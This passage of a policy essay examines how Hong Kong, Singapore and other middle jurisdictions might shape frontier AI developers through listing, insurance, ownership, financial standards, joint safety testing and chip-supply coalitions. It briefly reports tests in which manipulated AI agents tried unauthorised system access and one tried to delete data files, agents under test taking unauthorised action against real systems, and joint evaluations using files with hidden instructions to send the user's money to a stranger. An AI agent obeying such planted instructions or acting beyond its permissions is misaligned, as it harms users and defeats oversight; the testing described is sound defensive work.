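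The exchange has more leverage before a company sells its shares, because it can refuse to list them. After listing, its strongest penalty is to suspend trading in the shares or delist them, which hurts the shareholders the rules are meant to protect.

### Insurers can exclude, charge more or demand an audit

An insurance policy sets conditions for the customer who buys it, and the insurer enforces them by refusing to pay claims if the customer breaks them. The customer may be the developer or a business that uses the developer's models. Insurers can influence either in three ways.

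Insurers can exclude AI from a policy. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company with such an exclusion pays for any damage its chatbot causes, unless it can persuade the developer to pay instead. Insurers can also charge more for riskier models, or require an audit before offering cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, combines risk-based pricing with audits by insuring AI agents that pass an audit against its own standard.

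Lower insurance premiums for audited models are more likely to justify an audit when the developer has many customers. Suppose a bank would pay $3 million a year to insure its use of an unaudited model but $2 million if the developer had passed an audit, and the audit costs the developer $5 million. One bank's $1 million saving would not justify the audit, but ten banks would save $10 million between them, so the developer could pay for the audit and recover its cost through higher prices.

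Other hubs have more power over this route than Hong Kong does. Many of the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, are in Bermuda. Its regulator, the Bermuda Monetary Authority (BMA), opened a consultation on AI in August 2026. BMA (2026) warned about "uncontrolled model changes and unclear accountability" when firms use AI tools inside other companies' software. Both are problems for insurers too. For example, a developer can change a model overnight after an insurer has priced the risk.

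Insurance suits frequent, moderate losses better than rare disasters. Insurers set prices from past claims, and there are none for a frontier model that helps cause a pandemic. One flaw in a popular model could also harm thousands of policyholders at once, but insurers depend on most customers not claiming in the same year. An insurer that has capped a policy at $100 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $200 million or $200 billion. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as most do for drivers, but insurers must still be willing to sell it.

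### State and pension funds can negotiate as owners

Several sovereign wealth funds, which invest government money, already own parts of frontier developers or their parent companies. Norway's fund, the world's largest, owns around 1.5% of all listed shares, including large stakes in Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority have invested in Anthropic, and MGX of Abu Dhabi has invested in OpenAI.

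An investor has the most influence just before it invests, when it can ask for a board seat, regular safety reports or a promise to spend a certain amount on security. If the developer agrees to these terms in a contract, a court can enforce them. After investing, the investor can vote, question managers, publicise its objections or sell its shares.

A small shareholder has little influence over a developer. An investment of $1 billion in a developer worth $400 billion buys 0.25% of the company. Founders and early backers may also hold special voting rights, and if other investors are eager to buy, a developer can turn down one that asks difficult questions. A government may also have interests that discourage it from using its fund to press developers. Norway has long excluded companies from its fund on ethical grounds, but in November 2025 its parliament suspended new exclusions pending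 a review of the rules. The government feared that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the biggest American technology companies, on which much of its return depended. Gulf governments want data centres and access to chips, and may prefer to use their influence to get those.

Hong Kong can invest its own money through the Exchange Fund, which the HKMA manages and which holds about HK$4 trillion (roughly US$510 billion). The fund's main purpose is to back the currency, which requires safe assets that the HKMA can sell quickly, so large stakes in AI developers would be an odd choice. The fund could more realistically vote on AI safety at the listed technology companies whose shares it already holds.

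### How voluntary financial standards became law

Supporters of this view can point to two cases in which officials without any power to legislate changed the rules for banks almost everywhere.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, has met in Switzerland since 1975. Its decisions have no legal force. In 1988 it agreed that international banks should have capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Capital means money from a bank's owners and certain other long-term funds, which can absorb losses. A bank with $100 million in ordinary business loans needed $8 million of capital. Member governments wrote the standard into law. Many other governments that had no part in drafting it did the same, because foreign regulators and lenders trusted banks that met it. More than 100 countries eventually adopted it. The committee now reviews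 its members' laws and publishes the results.

In *Priorities for 2026 and Beyond*, the HKMA plans to write local guidance based on the Basel Committee's new principles for managing suppliers. These international principles are not law, but through the guidance they could affect what a Hong Kong bank demands from an AI developer.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, is tougher. Its 40 recommendations include requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Teams of officials from other countries inspect each jurisdiction, and the FATF publishes a "grey list" of those with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere then treat payments from a listed country with more suspicion. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being on the list reduces the money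 flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the recommendations, and Hong Kong put its customer checks into a statute in 2012.

The FATF also reached technology companies when it extended its standards in 2018 and 2019 to businesses that exchange or hold cryptocurrency. Governments then began to license these businesses and make them check their customers, as Hong Kong did in 2023. This is the more useful precedent for AI because governments regulated the companies directly, which the bank supervision route did not do. Crypto companies then had to change, whereas pressure from their banks had not been enough.

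### Twelve practices for AI in finance

The nearest thing to a Basel standard for AI comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions, including Hong Kong and Singapore. It consulted on twelve "sound practices" in June 2026 and published the final version on 15 October, the same day as the HKMA's framework. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists them all. In groups, they ask a financial institution to do the following:

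- **Practices 1 to 4, on governance:** match AI to the firm's strategy and appetite for risk, decide who is responsible, add AI to existing risk management with records of where the firm uses it, and keep revising all this as the technology changes.
- **Practices 5 to 10, on each use of AI:** assess the risks before and during use, choose a model that suits the task, keep data accurate and secure, understand how the system reaches its results or add controls where that is impossible, test it regularly, and have people supervise it in proportion to the risk.
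- **Practices 11 and 12, on security and suppliers:** defend against cyber threats specific to AI, and manage dependence on outside providers, including the danger of relying on too few of them.

The final text has more on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers than the draft. One of its case studies describes tests at a large life insurer, in which people could manipulate AI agents into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

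The practices are voluntary. The FSB calls them a "menu" in its material on the draft (FSB, 2026) and has announced no inspections or lists like the FATF's. Lawyers and banks still expect them to matter. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that they will influence supervisors. In its consultation response, the Global Financial Markets Association, a lobby group for large banks, asked regulators not to turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026), which suggests it sees this as a real possibility.

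The drafting also shows a hub's influence. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, led the group that worked on AI, under a committee chaired by Michelle Bowman of the US Federal Reserve. Singapore has no frontier developer, yet one of its officials had a leading part in a text that supervisors in both Washington and Beijing can use.

Frontier developers seem to have paid little attention to the FSB's draft. The FSB (2026) published more than 100 responses, from banks, insurers, exchanges, consultants and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or any other frontier developer, though trade groups such as techUK may have spoken for some of them. Developers would probably have responded if they had expected the practices to change how they train models.

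### Rules for using AI are not rules for training it

The obvious objection is that almost all of this concerns how banks use AI. A bank can obey the SFC and the HKMA and follow all twelve FSB practices without any developer changing a model. The FSB (2026) said in June that it had not written the practices to deal with the recent risks from frontier models, although some of the practices would help. It published the draft after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed financial regulators, according to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*.

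The objection is strongest against bank supervision. Banks want models that are accurate, secure and always available, which developers already have commercial reasons to provide. Banks have much less reason to pay for safeguards against biological weapons, because the victims would mostly be other people. Banks do fear cyberattacks, but refusing to buy a dangerous model does not stop criminals from using it against them.

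Banks can more plausibly affect the release of models and access to them. A contract might require a developer to give notice before replacing a model, keep an older version available, or report security incidents within a few days. Developers can offer such terms to banks alone, so the terms might not benefit anyone else. But if a bank demands proof that a model resists manipulation, the developer may have to improve the model's training, which would benefit all its customers.

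The objection applies less to listing, insurance and ownership because they can bind the developer directly. For example, an investor could fund a developer only if it reserves a share of its computing power for safety research, and an insurer could require tests before each release. But so far these parties have chosen to ask mostly about money, and the listing example shows how quickly a costly demand would drive a developer to a competitor.

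A modest version of the supervisory route would avoid much of this difficulty. The HKMA could tell banks not to use a closed model for critical work unless its developer has a published safety framework and lets outside experts test its models. Developers that follow the EU's Code already do most of this, so they would have little reason to refuse. Other developers would have to decide whether selling to Hong Kong's banks is worth the effort. Because the banks would all ask for the same evidence, a developer could not avoid the requirement by turning to a different bank.

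## The case for hubs as meeting places and test sites

A rule that developers must let in outside experts works only if there are experts the developers trust. Some people think a hub can gain influence by supplying such experts, as well as meeting places and courts that foreigners will accept. Hong Kong and Singapore cannot force OpenAI or Alibaba to do anything, but they can offer services that Americans and Chinese both want and have trouble getting from each other. For example, engineers in both countries might like to compare how they test whether a model can help make biological weapons. This may be easier in a third city, hosted by someone who competes with neither side.

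The host gains some power because it chooses the guests, sets the agenda and often writes the first draft of any resulting document. But if it uses the meeting to press its own demands, either side can go elsewhere.

### Hong Kong's proposals and first meetings

Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong (HKU), has made this case for the city for several years. In *Hong Kong Can Serve as a Critical Site for Sino-American AI Engagement* (2024), he argued that Hong Kong still has more freedom and room for manoeuvre than the rest of China.

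Wong and Chan (2026) go further in *Hong Kong is the hub for China's AI IPOs*. (Tony Chan is a former president of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.) They want the city to stay out of the race for more powerful models, set legal precedents for business disputes about AI, and hold an annual summit on AI ethics and governance that includes more people from countries such events tend to neglect. Hong Kong would then be a bridge between China and the West, and between rich and poor countries. Wong and Chan do not name any developer or government decision that the summit should change, so it would be hard to judge whether it succeeded.

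It is clearer how the legal proposal would work. Suppose a Shenzhen company sells an AI agent to a retailer in Jakarta, and the agent orders ten thousand of the wrong item. If the contract provides for arbitration in Hong Kong, the retailer can enforce an award in more than 170 countries under a 1958 treaty. It can also ask mainland courts to freeze the seller's assets before the arbitrators decide, an option available since 2019 that gives Hong Kong an advantage over most other cities.

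*Hong Kong's Cutting Edge in the World of AI Power* (2026) proposes that the city become both an arbitration hub and a source of precedents on liability. These aims are in tension because arbitration is usually private and its awards do not bind later cases. Precedents have to come from court judgments, which companies often choose arbitration to avoid. Hong Kong would have to wait for a suitable case, but a judgment that made developers pay for their agents' mistakes could affect products sold under Hong Kong contracts, and judges in other common-law countries might follow it.

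HKU is developing a Hong Kong Global AI Governance Hub with similar aims. Its mission is to train leaders, particularly from South, Southeast, West and Central Asia, and to recommend policies that would make the city a centre of AI governance. It is also meant to encourage dialogue about US-China coordination and educate the public.

The Hub's news page describes one meeting, the Victoria Harbour Roundtable on Global AI Cooperation, held at a Hong Kong hotel on 12 April. It was a closed-door "Track 1.5" dialogue, in which officials join academics and businesspeople without formally speaking for their governments. Participants discussed Hong Kong's prospects as a governance hub, AI safety and regulation across borders, and what universities could contribute. The Hub's public account mentions findings and recommendations but doesn't say what they were or name any participants. Officials might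 not attend such meetings if they were public, but without names, outsiders can't tell whether the American government or a frontier developer sent anyone.

HKU also held a public conference on 10 and 11 April 2026, with 38 speakers and over 400 participants. HKU IDEAS's *Hong Kong Global AI Governance Conference 2026* (2026) lists speakers from SenseTime and Alibaba's research institute. The American speakers came mostly from universities, especially Harvard, and none came from a frontier developer. The organisers did not seek an agreed statement.

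Hong Kong's officials describe the city's role in two ways that are hard to reconcile. King Au, who runs the city's Financial Services Development Council, called Hong Kong "neutral ground" for discussing AI ethics and standards (Li, 2025, *Hong Kong to lead in sustainable AI finance*). In July 2026 Paul Chan, the Financial Secretary, called it "a strategic base for mainland AI enterprises looking to expand overseas" (Li, 2026, South China Morning Post). American developers might doubt that a host promoting their competitors is neutral, and Beijing's control over what the city can host could add to that doubt.

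### Singapore's research agenda and joint tests

Singapore has achieved more with its meetings. In April 2025, two months after the Paris summit, it gathered more than 100 people from 11 countries to discuss AI safety research. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta attended. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped plan the event, told Euronews (2025) that the Paris summit had given people the false impression that there was no agreement about AI safety.

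The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. Contributors took part as individuals, so the text did not commit their employers to anything.

A second meeting, in May 2026, drew people from 13 countries and produced an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It adds a fourth area, preparing society for the harms that prevention fails to stop. One of its priorities is testing a model before its developer publishes the weights, to see what the model could do if a malicious user retrained it. Another is finding ways to remove dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that retraining cannot bring it back. A companion report gives ten principles for managing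 AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it.

Competing AI companies can agree on safety matters because they lose little by sharing safety research, and an accident at one company hurts them all. Casper and colleagues compare them to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on aviation safety.

The lists of contributors suggest that Singapore is getting better at bringing the two sides together. In 2025 the contributors from mainland China worked at universities and research institutes. In 2026 Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei took part alongside the American developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are still missing. Because Z.ai and MiniMax are listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, Hong Kong might find it easier than Singapore to bring them in.

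But it is easy to agree on what researchers should study, and the Consensus does not require any developer to delay a release or give up a capability. Casper and colleagues themselves say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) mentions offers to fund the priority projects, which would be useful, but there is no public record of a developer changing a model because of the Consensus.

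Singapore also runs tests with other governments' AI safety institutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of their network: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network's first joint test used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading and general knowledge, and mostly showed that the institutes needed to make their methods more consistent, according to South Korea's AI Safety Institute.

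*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second test, in which Singapore gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Another AI model graded the answers, and people from the institutes checked the grades. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by up to about 10–15%. In Cantonese, the models mixed in similar languages and sometimes gave a warning followed by partial instructions for causing harm. Most people in Hong Kong speak Cantonese, but no Hong Kong body took part in the test.

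The third test covered agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, which Singapore ran in nine languages. Britain led a separate set of hacking tests. In some of the 158 tasks, the user asked for something harmless, such as reading a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent failed if it obeyed the hidden instruction or refused the harmless request. UK AISI reports that the two models' best pass rates in any language were about 57% and 35%, compared with up to 99% in the earlier tests of conversation. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

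Nine of the network's ten members, all but the United States, took part in the second and third tests. The institutes did not publish scores under the models' names, and they said improving test methods mattered more than the results. This probably makes it easier to cooperate, but it also spares developers any embarrassment. The only visible change was in the testing itself. For example, the institutes used one AI judge in the second test and two in the third so they could compare the judges' mistakes.

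### How testing skill becomes influence

The evidence that testing affects developers is stronger in Britain. Developers let AISI test some frontier models before release. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for biological, cyber and other risks. Developers agree partly because government testers may know things about weapons and hacking that a company cannot easily learn, and partly because fixing a flaw costs less before criminals find it.

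In September 2025 OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of the reports had led to fixes. Anthropic said the same month that government testers had found an attack that led it to redesign part of its safeguards, because a patch would not have been enough. These improvements protected users far beyond Britain, and no British law required them. But both accounts come from the companies, and neither describes a finding that stopped a release.

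AISI costs about £66 million a year. The HK$1 billion that Hong Kong committed to its new AI research institute would fund a similar body for roughly a year and a half, so money is not the main obstacle. Trust is a greater one, because an American developer would be reluctant to hand an unreleased model to a laboratory in a Chinese city. Hong Kong could start with Chinese open-weight models, which it can test without anyone's permission, and concentrate on Cantonese and financial work. If the findings were good, Chinese developers might offer access before release. The laboratory would need strong containment, because agents under test at AISI have taken unauthorised action against real systems.

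Testing methods can also spread. Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect are free programs for evaluating models, and the institutes have used both in their joint work. Anyone who uses a ready-made test also accepts its developers' view of what counts as failure. In July 2026 the network, now called NAAIMES, completed its first shared guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), on how to choose automated tests, run them and make the results comparable. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, recommends the guidance to organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

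Singapore is now also setting standards for companies that test AI. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) describes a programme, announced in May, to accredit private testing companies. If banks and other buyers insisted on accredited tests, developers would have to meet a standard that Singapore helped write.

Some members have more influence over these standards than others. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, said that the network's early consensus reflected much of the institute's own work, and that it would keep advocating for American interests there. Kenya had far less influence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls Kenya's role in the second test "extractive collaboration", because Kenya graded answers in Swahili but did not choose the models or define the measures. It contributed ten fraud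 tasks to the third test. If Hong Kong wants to influence standards, it should write tests as well as help grade them.

### Rival venues

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Britain, South Korea, France and India have all hosted international AI summits. A developer or government that dislikes one host's agenda can choose from many others.

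Shanghai is Hong Kong's most awkward rival. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement there to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body based in the city. Its aims include making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN, although António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing. China's president, Xi Jinping, promised 5,000 AI training places over five years.

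Many of these countries are in the regions where HKU's Hub hopes to train leaders. Beijing could have based WAICO in Hong Kong, as it did with the International Organization for Mediation, a dispute-settlement body that 33 countries founded in 2025. Beijing seems to see Hong Kong as a place for law and finance and Shanghai as its place for AI diplomacy. That leaves Hong Kong an opening to host talks with Americans, who are less likely to attend meetings of a Chinese-led organisation.

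The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every member state. At the first session, in Geneva, governments disagreed about its scope, its priorities and what institutions AI governance needs, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The second session will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and a separate scientific panel will present its findings there. The session's co-chairs are the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean country of about 50,000 people. They must try to get governments to agree on priorities before a wider UN review in September 2027. A small state can therefore gain some control over the agenda without a conference centre or a testing laboratory, but Hong Kong cannot do so this way because it has no seat of its own at the UN.

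Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) was a briefing for people attending another dialogue in July. The divide makes neutral hosts more useful, but it also leaves the two sides with less common ground.

### What unofficial talks have achieved

In *Three ways Hong Kong can help thaw China-US relations*, Wong accepts that talks between people who cannot commit their governments or companies may not directly affect policy, but thinks they can prevent dangerous misunderstandings. Sceptics say such talks change nothing, and prevented misunderstandings leave little evidence to the contrary, so it is more useful to look at cases where unofficial talks came before a definite change.

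The best-known cases are about nuclear weapons. From 1957 American, Soviet and other scientists met at the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where they began. In the 1960s American participants argued that missile defences would make the arms race worse, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Their Soviet colleagues disagreed at first, but in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting such defences. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, gives the scientists part of the credit in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). The governments had other reasons to sign, since the defences were expensive and did not work well.

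A case from 1986 is closer to what an AI test site might do. The American government doubted that it could reliably check Soviet compliance with limits on nuclear tests. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. Within months American scientists were taking measurements in a place their government had never been able to inspect. In 1988 each government measured an explosion at the other's site, and in 1990 a treaty limiting the size of tests came into force, 16 years after its signature. The private project showed that the Soviet Union would accept foreign monitors on its territory, though it did not cause everything that followed.

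A small host can help adversaries reach an agreement, as Norway did with Israel and the Palestinians. In January 1993 two Israeli academics began secret meetings there with Palestinian officials, under the cover of a Norwegian research institute. Israeli officials joined in May, and the two sides signed the first Oslo Accord in September. Norway could not make them keep the agreement, and the peace process later collapsed.

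These examples are famous because they produced results, and far more dialogues have probably produced none. In the successful cases, the participants could reach people in power. Yevgeny Velikhov, who arranged the Soviet side of the 1986 project, advised Mikhail Gorbachev. Political leaders also already wanted progress, and a host cannot create that desire.

AI has a few weaker examples. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University had been discussing military AI in unofficial talks since 2019, but the American government had already adopted this policy, so the talks may have made little difference. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, an official meeting hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies, including OpenAI and Z.ai, promised to publish safety frameworks. Amazon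 and Meta published their first ones by February 2025. Neither host could require this, though the companies decided what their frameworks contained.

Judging by what is public, the Victoria Harbour Roundtable does not yet resemble the successful cases. A joint project would give participants work to do between meetings. For example, American and mainland researchers could test the same Chinese open-weight model in Hong Kong and publish joint results. Neither government would have to sign an agreement, and developers on both sides could check the findings themselves.

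## The case for joint pressure by many jurisdictions

A jurisdiction that hosts talks can only help people who already want to talk. Some campaigners and researchers want to influence developers, or the American and Chinese governments, even when those developers or governments do not want to listen. They argue that jurisdictions too weak to exert this influence alone could do so together.

In the earlier example, a market that brought in $50 million a year could not get a safeguard costing $100 million, because the developer would rather leave. But if three such markets demand it together, the developer has $150 million at stake, so it applies the safeguard everywhere and keeps the remaining $50 million. The three governments have to ask for the same safeguard, because three different ones costing $100 million each would drive the developer out of all three markets.

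A group of countries could also put pressure on developers through the supply of chips, which no frontier developer can do without.

### Who controls the chip supply chain

An AI chip starts as a silicon wafer. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and print circuits on it with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and a factory repeats these and many other steps until the chip is finished. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. Four jurisdictions outside the AI leaders dominate parts of this chain:

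- In the Netherlands, ASML makes all of the world's EUV machines, about 70 a year.
- In Japan, Tokyo Electron makes roughly 90% of the machines that coat wafers, by its own estimates in recent years. Japanese companies also supply many of the chemicals.
- In South Korea, SK hynix earned 50% of the revenue from high-bandwidth memory in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung earned 33%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). Micron, an American company, had most of the rest.
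- In Taiwan, TSMC had a record 72.5% of the market for making chips to other companies' designs in the same quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) gives Samsung 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%.

Withholding these supplies would be very expensive. SMIC's 5.4% share was worth just over $3 billion, so TSMC's share must have been worth about $40 billion in that quarter alone. Samsung and SK hynix sold $128 billion of DRAM, the type of chip used to make high-bandwidth memory, in the third quarter (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, iNews24). That is about a quarter of South Korea's GDP for the period, although sales and GDP measure different things. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. A government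 could reduce the damage by withholding only the supplies meant for AI, but these are among the most profitable.

A country that restricts exports may also lose its customers permanently. Liu (2026) recounts in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that when Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* calls this kind of leverage a "depreciating asset", since a country may be able to use it only once.

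Some of the leverage over China is already gone. ASML has been unable to sell EUV machines there since 2019, so the Netherlands cannot threaten to stop those sales. ORF Middle East's *ASML bottleneck* reports that China has also made progress towards its own prototype EUV machine, and argues that export controls can speed up self-reliance. The Chinese memory maker CXMT raised its share of DRAM revenue from 5% to 9% in a year (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*), but it has made less progress in high-bandwidth memory.

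### Why one chokepoint is not enough

The Netherlands has the clearest monopoly, so its experience is a good test of how much influence a chokepoint gives a country. From 2022 to 2024, the American government pressed the Dutch to restrict sales of an older type of ASML machine to China. *Challenges to Chokepoints* draws on interviews with former senior officials from both countries about the negotiations.

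The Dutch did impose controls, in June 2023, and some details look like concessions to them. The United States restricted its own companies first, and ASML kept shipping machines to China for months after the deal. But the Americans had other reasons to restrict their companies, and they had agreed the timetable in advance. They also had more leverage, because the foreign direct product rule lets the United States control goods made abroad with American technology. ASML's EUV machines use a light source made by its subsidiary in San Diego. The former American officials said they had held back mainly to protect their alliances, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

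Dylan concludes that a middle power needs three things to have real leverage. Leading powers must be unable to replace what it supplies, cutting off the supply must hurt them more than it hurts the middle power, and the middle power must be able to withstand retaliation long enough. The Netherlands meets only the first condition.

A coalition could help with the other two, but it would not make the threat much bigger. Chipmakers need all of these inputs, so any of the four jurisdictions could in principle stop production alone. Partners would make the threat more believable, because they could share the losses and make it harder for a superpower to punish one country.

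The Netherlands also has a practical reason to want partners. TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix buy most of ASML's EUV machines, so a Dutch embargo would hit Taiwan and South Korea before it hit any American developer. It would also take effect slowly, because new machines add capacity for later years and developers would keep the chips they already had. An embargo on finished chips or memory would start delaying new data centres much sooner.

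But BISI's *US-Led Tech Supply Chain Alignment 'Pax Silica'* lists Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands as members of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing technology supply chains. Taiwan has attended as a guest. To put pressure on the United States, all four would have to use as leverage a supply chain they are helping it protect.

### Trade only with jurisdictions that meet a standard

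Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a less confrontational arrangement. States would create an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions, much as aviation bodies check whether a country supervises its airlines properly. It would work as follows:

1. The organisation sets minimum safety standards with help from national regulators and companies.
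2. Each member writes the standards into law and enforces them on its own developers.
3. The organisation audits the member and certifies it if the laws are adequate and the regulator can enforce them.
4. Members refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They can also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

In one version, members would require licences for AI companies, large data centres and the development of any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the EU's. On the estimates given earlier, it would cover Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 4, which both fall below the EU threshold. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

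If an organisation certified jurisdictions, each government would inspect its own developers. The United States would not have to let foreign inspectors see how Anthropic trains its models, which makes the scheme easier to accept. A small state without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

The most original part of the proposal by Trager and colleagues is its enforcement mechanism, which would make the trade restrictions a condition of certification. International agreements often fail because punishing a rule-breaker is a burden that each member would rather leave to others. Under the proposal, a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate, so punishment would happen automatically unless members agreed to stop it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that such a strict agreement would be harder to start, and that the departure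 of a few large markets could lead others to leave.

Joint pressure has good precedents. The United States can bar airlines from countries that do not meet international aviation standards. The FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, found that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, although these figures don't measure how much money laundering the recommendations prevented.

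AI is harder to check than aircraft. A customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer designed a car with help from a banned model, and anyone can download an open-weight model without going through customs. The proposal also assumes that the leading AI states have begun to regulate their own developers. If the United States stayed out, members would have to give up American models to enforce the agreement against it, and few governments would impose that on their own businesses.

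A smaller club of like-minded countries could start without waiting for everyone. Trager and colleagues think such a club would be quicker to set up and its members would trust each other more, but other states would be less likely to accept its standards.

Hong Kong might be able to join an AI organisation separately from mainland China, as it has with the FATF. Certification would then give Hong Kong a reason to license large data centres and developers, which it does not do now.

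### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have a much more ambitious plan. They want middle powers to sign a binding treaty to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the paper behind the plan, argues that if middle powers do nothing, the leader's advantage can only grow once AI has automated most AI research. Countries without frontier AI would then have to ally themselves with a superpower and hope that it kept control of its AI and respected their independence after it won.

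The treaty would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, no member would be bound by restrictions too weak to work. Once it took effect, members would limit exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and stop buying AI services from them. If a country went ahead with dangerous research, all members would respond together, moving from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

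Members would also need to know whether anyone was breaking the rules. The plan relies for this on a separate draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. MIRI's *Summary* of that draft describes how countries that do not trust each other could verify compliance. The draft also allows sanctions, restrictions on assets and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence.

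The EU and India alone would just meet the entry threshold, since the EU has about 18% of world GDP and 5.5% of the population, and India has about 3.5% and 18%. But they would have only one of the four chokepoints, ASML. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could do far more to slow down AI development, but they could not start the treaty themselves because they have much less than 20% of the world's population. A threshold based on shares of chip production would fit the plan's purpose better.

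Conjecture and ControlAI expect the coalition to grow because each new member makes it more expensive to stay outside. Eventually one superpower might join to put the other at a disadvantage, leaving the last holdout isolated. They say the pressure has to come early, because a government that believes it is close to a decisive advantage may accept enormous economic losses to reach it, in which case sanctions would no longer stop it.

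Governments seem unlikely to agree to this today, but MIRI's *The Coalition* argues that rivals have often joined forces against a serious enough threat. Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran both fought the Islamic State in Iraq. In those cases, though, the enemy was already seizing territory. The signatories would have to make sacrifices before superintelligence existed, while AI companies were offering them useful products.

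### Looser coalitions and red lines

Siyi Liu, a researcher at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, favours small groups of countries that cooperate on particular parts of the supply chain. Members would keep their own rules as long as these achieved equivalent results. Liu's example is the light-based components in advanced AI chips. A French company makes the underlying material, an Israeli company makes the wafers, and American and Swedish companies make the lasers. Each country needs the others, so none can easily bully the rest. Liu calls this "balanced interdependence" and expects it to increase the members' joint bargaining power.

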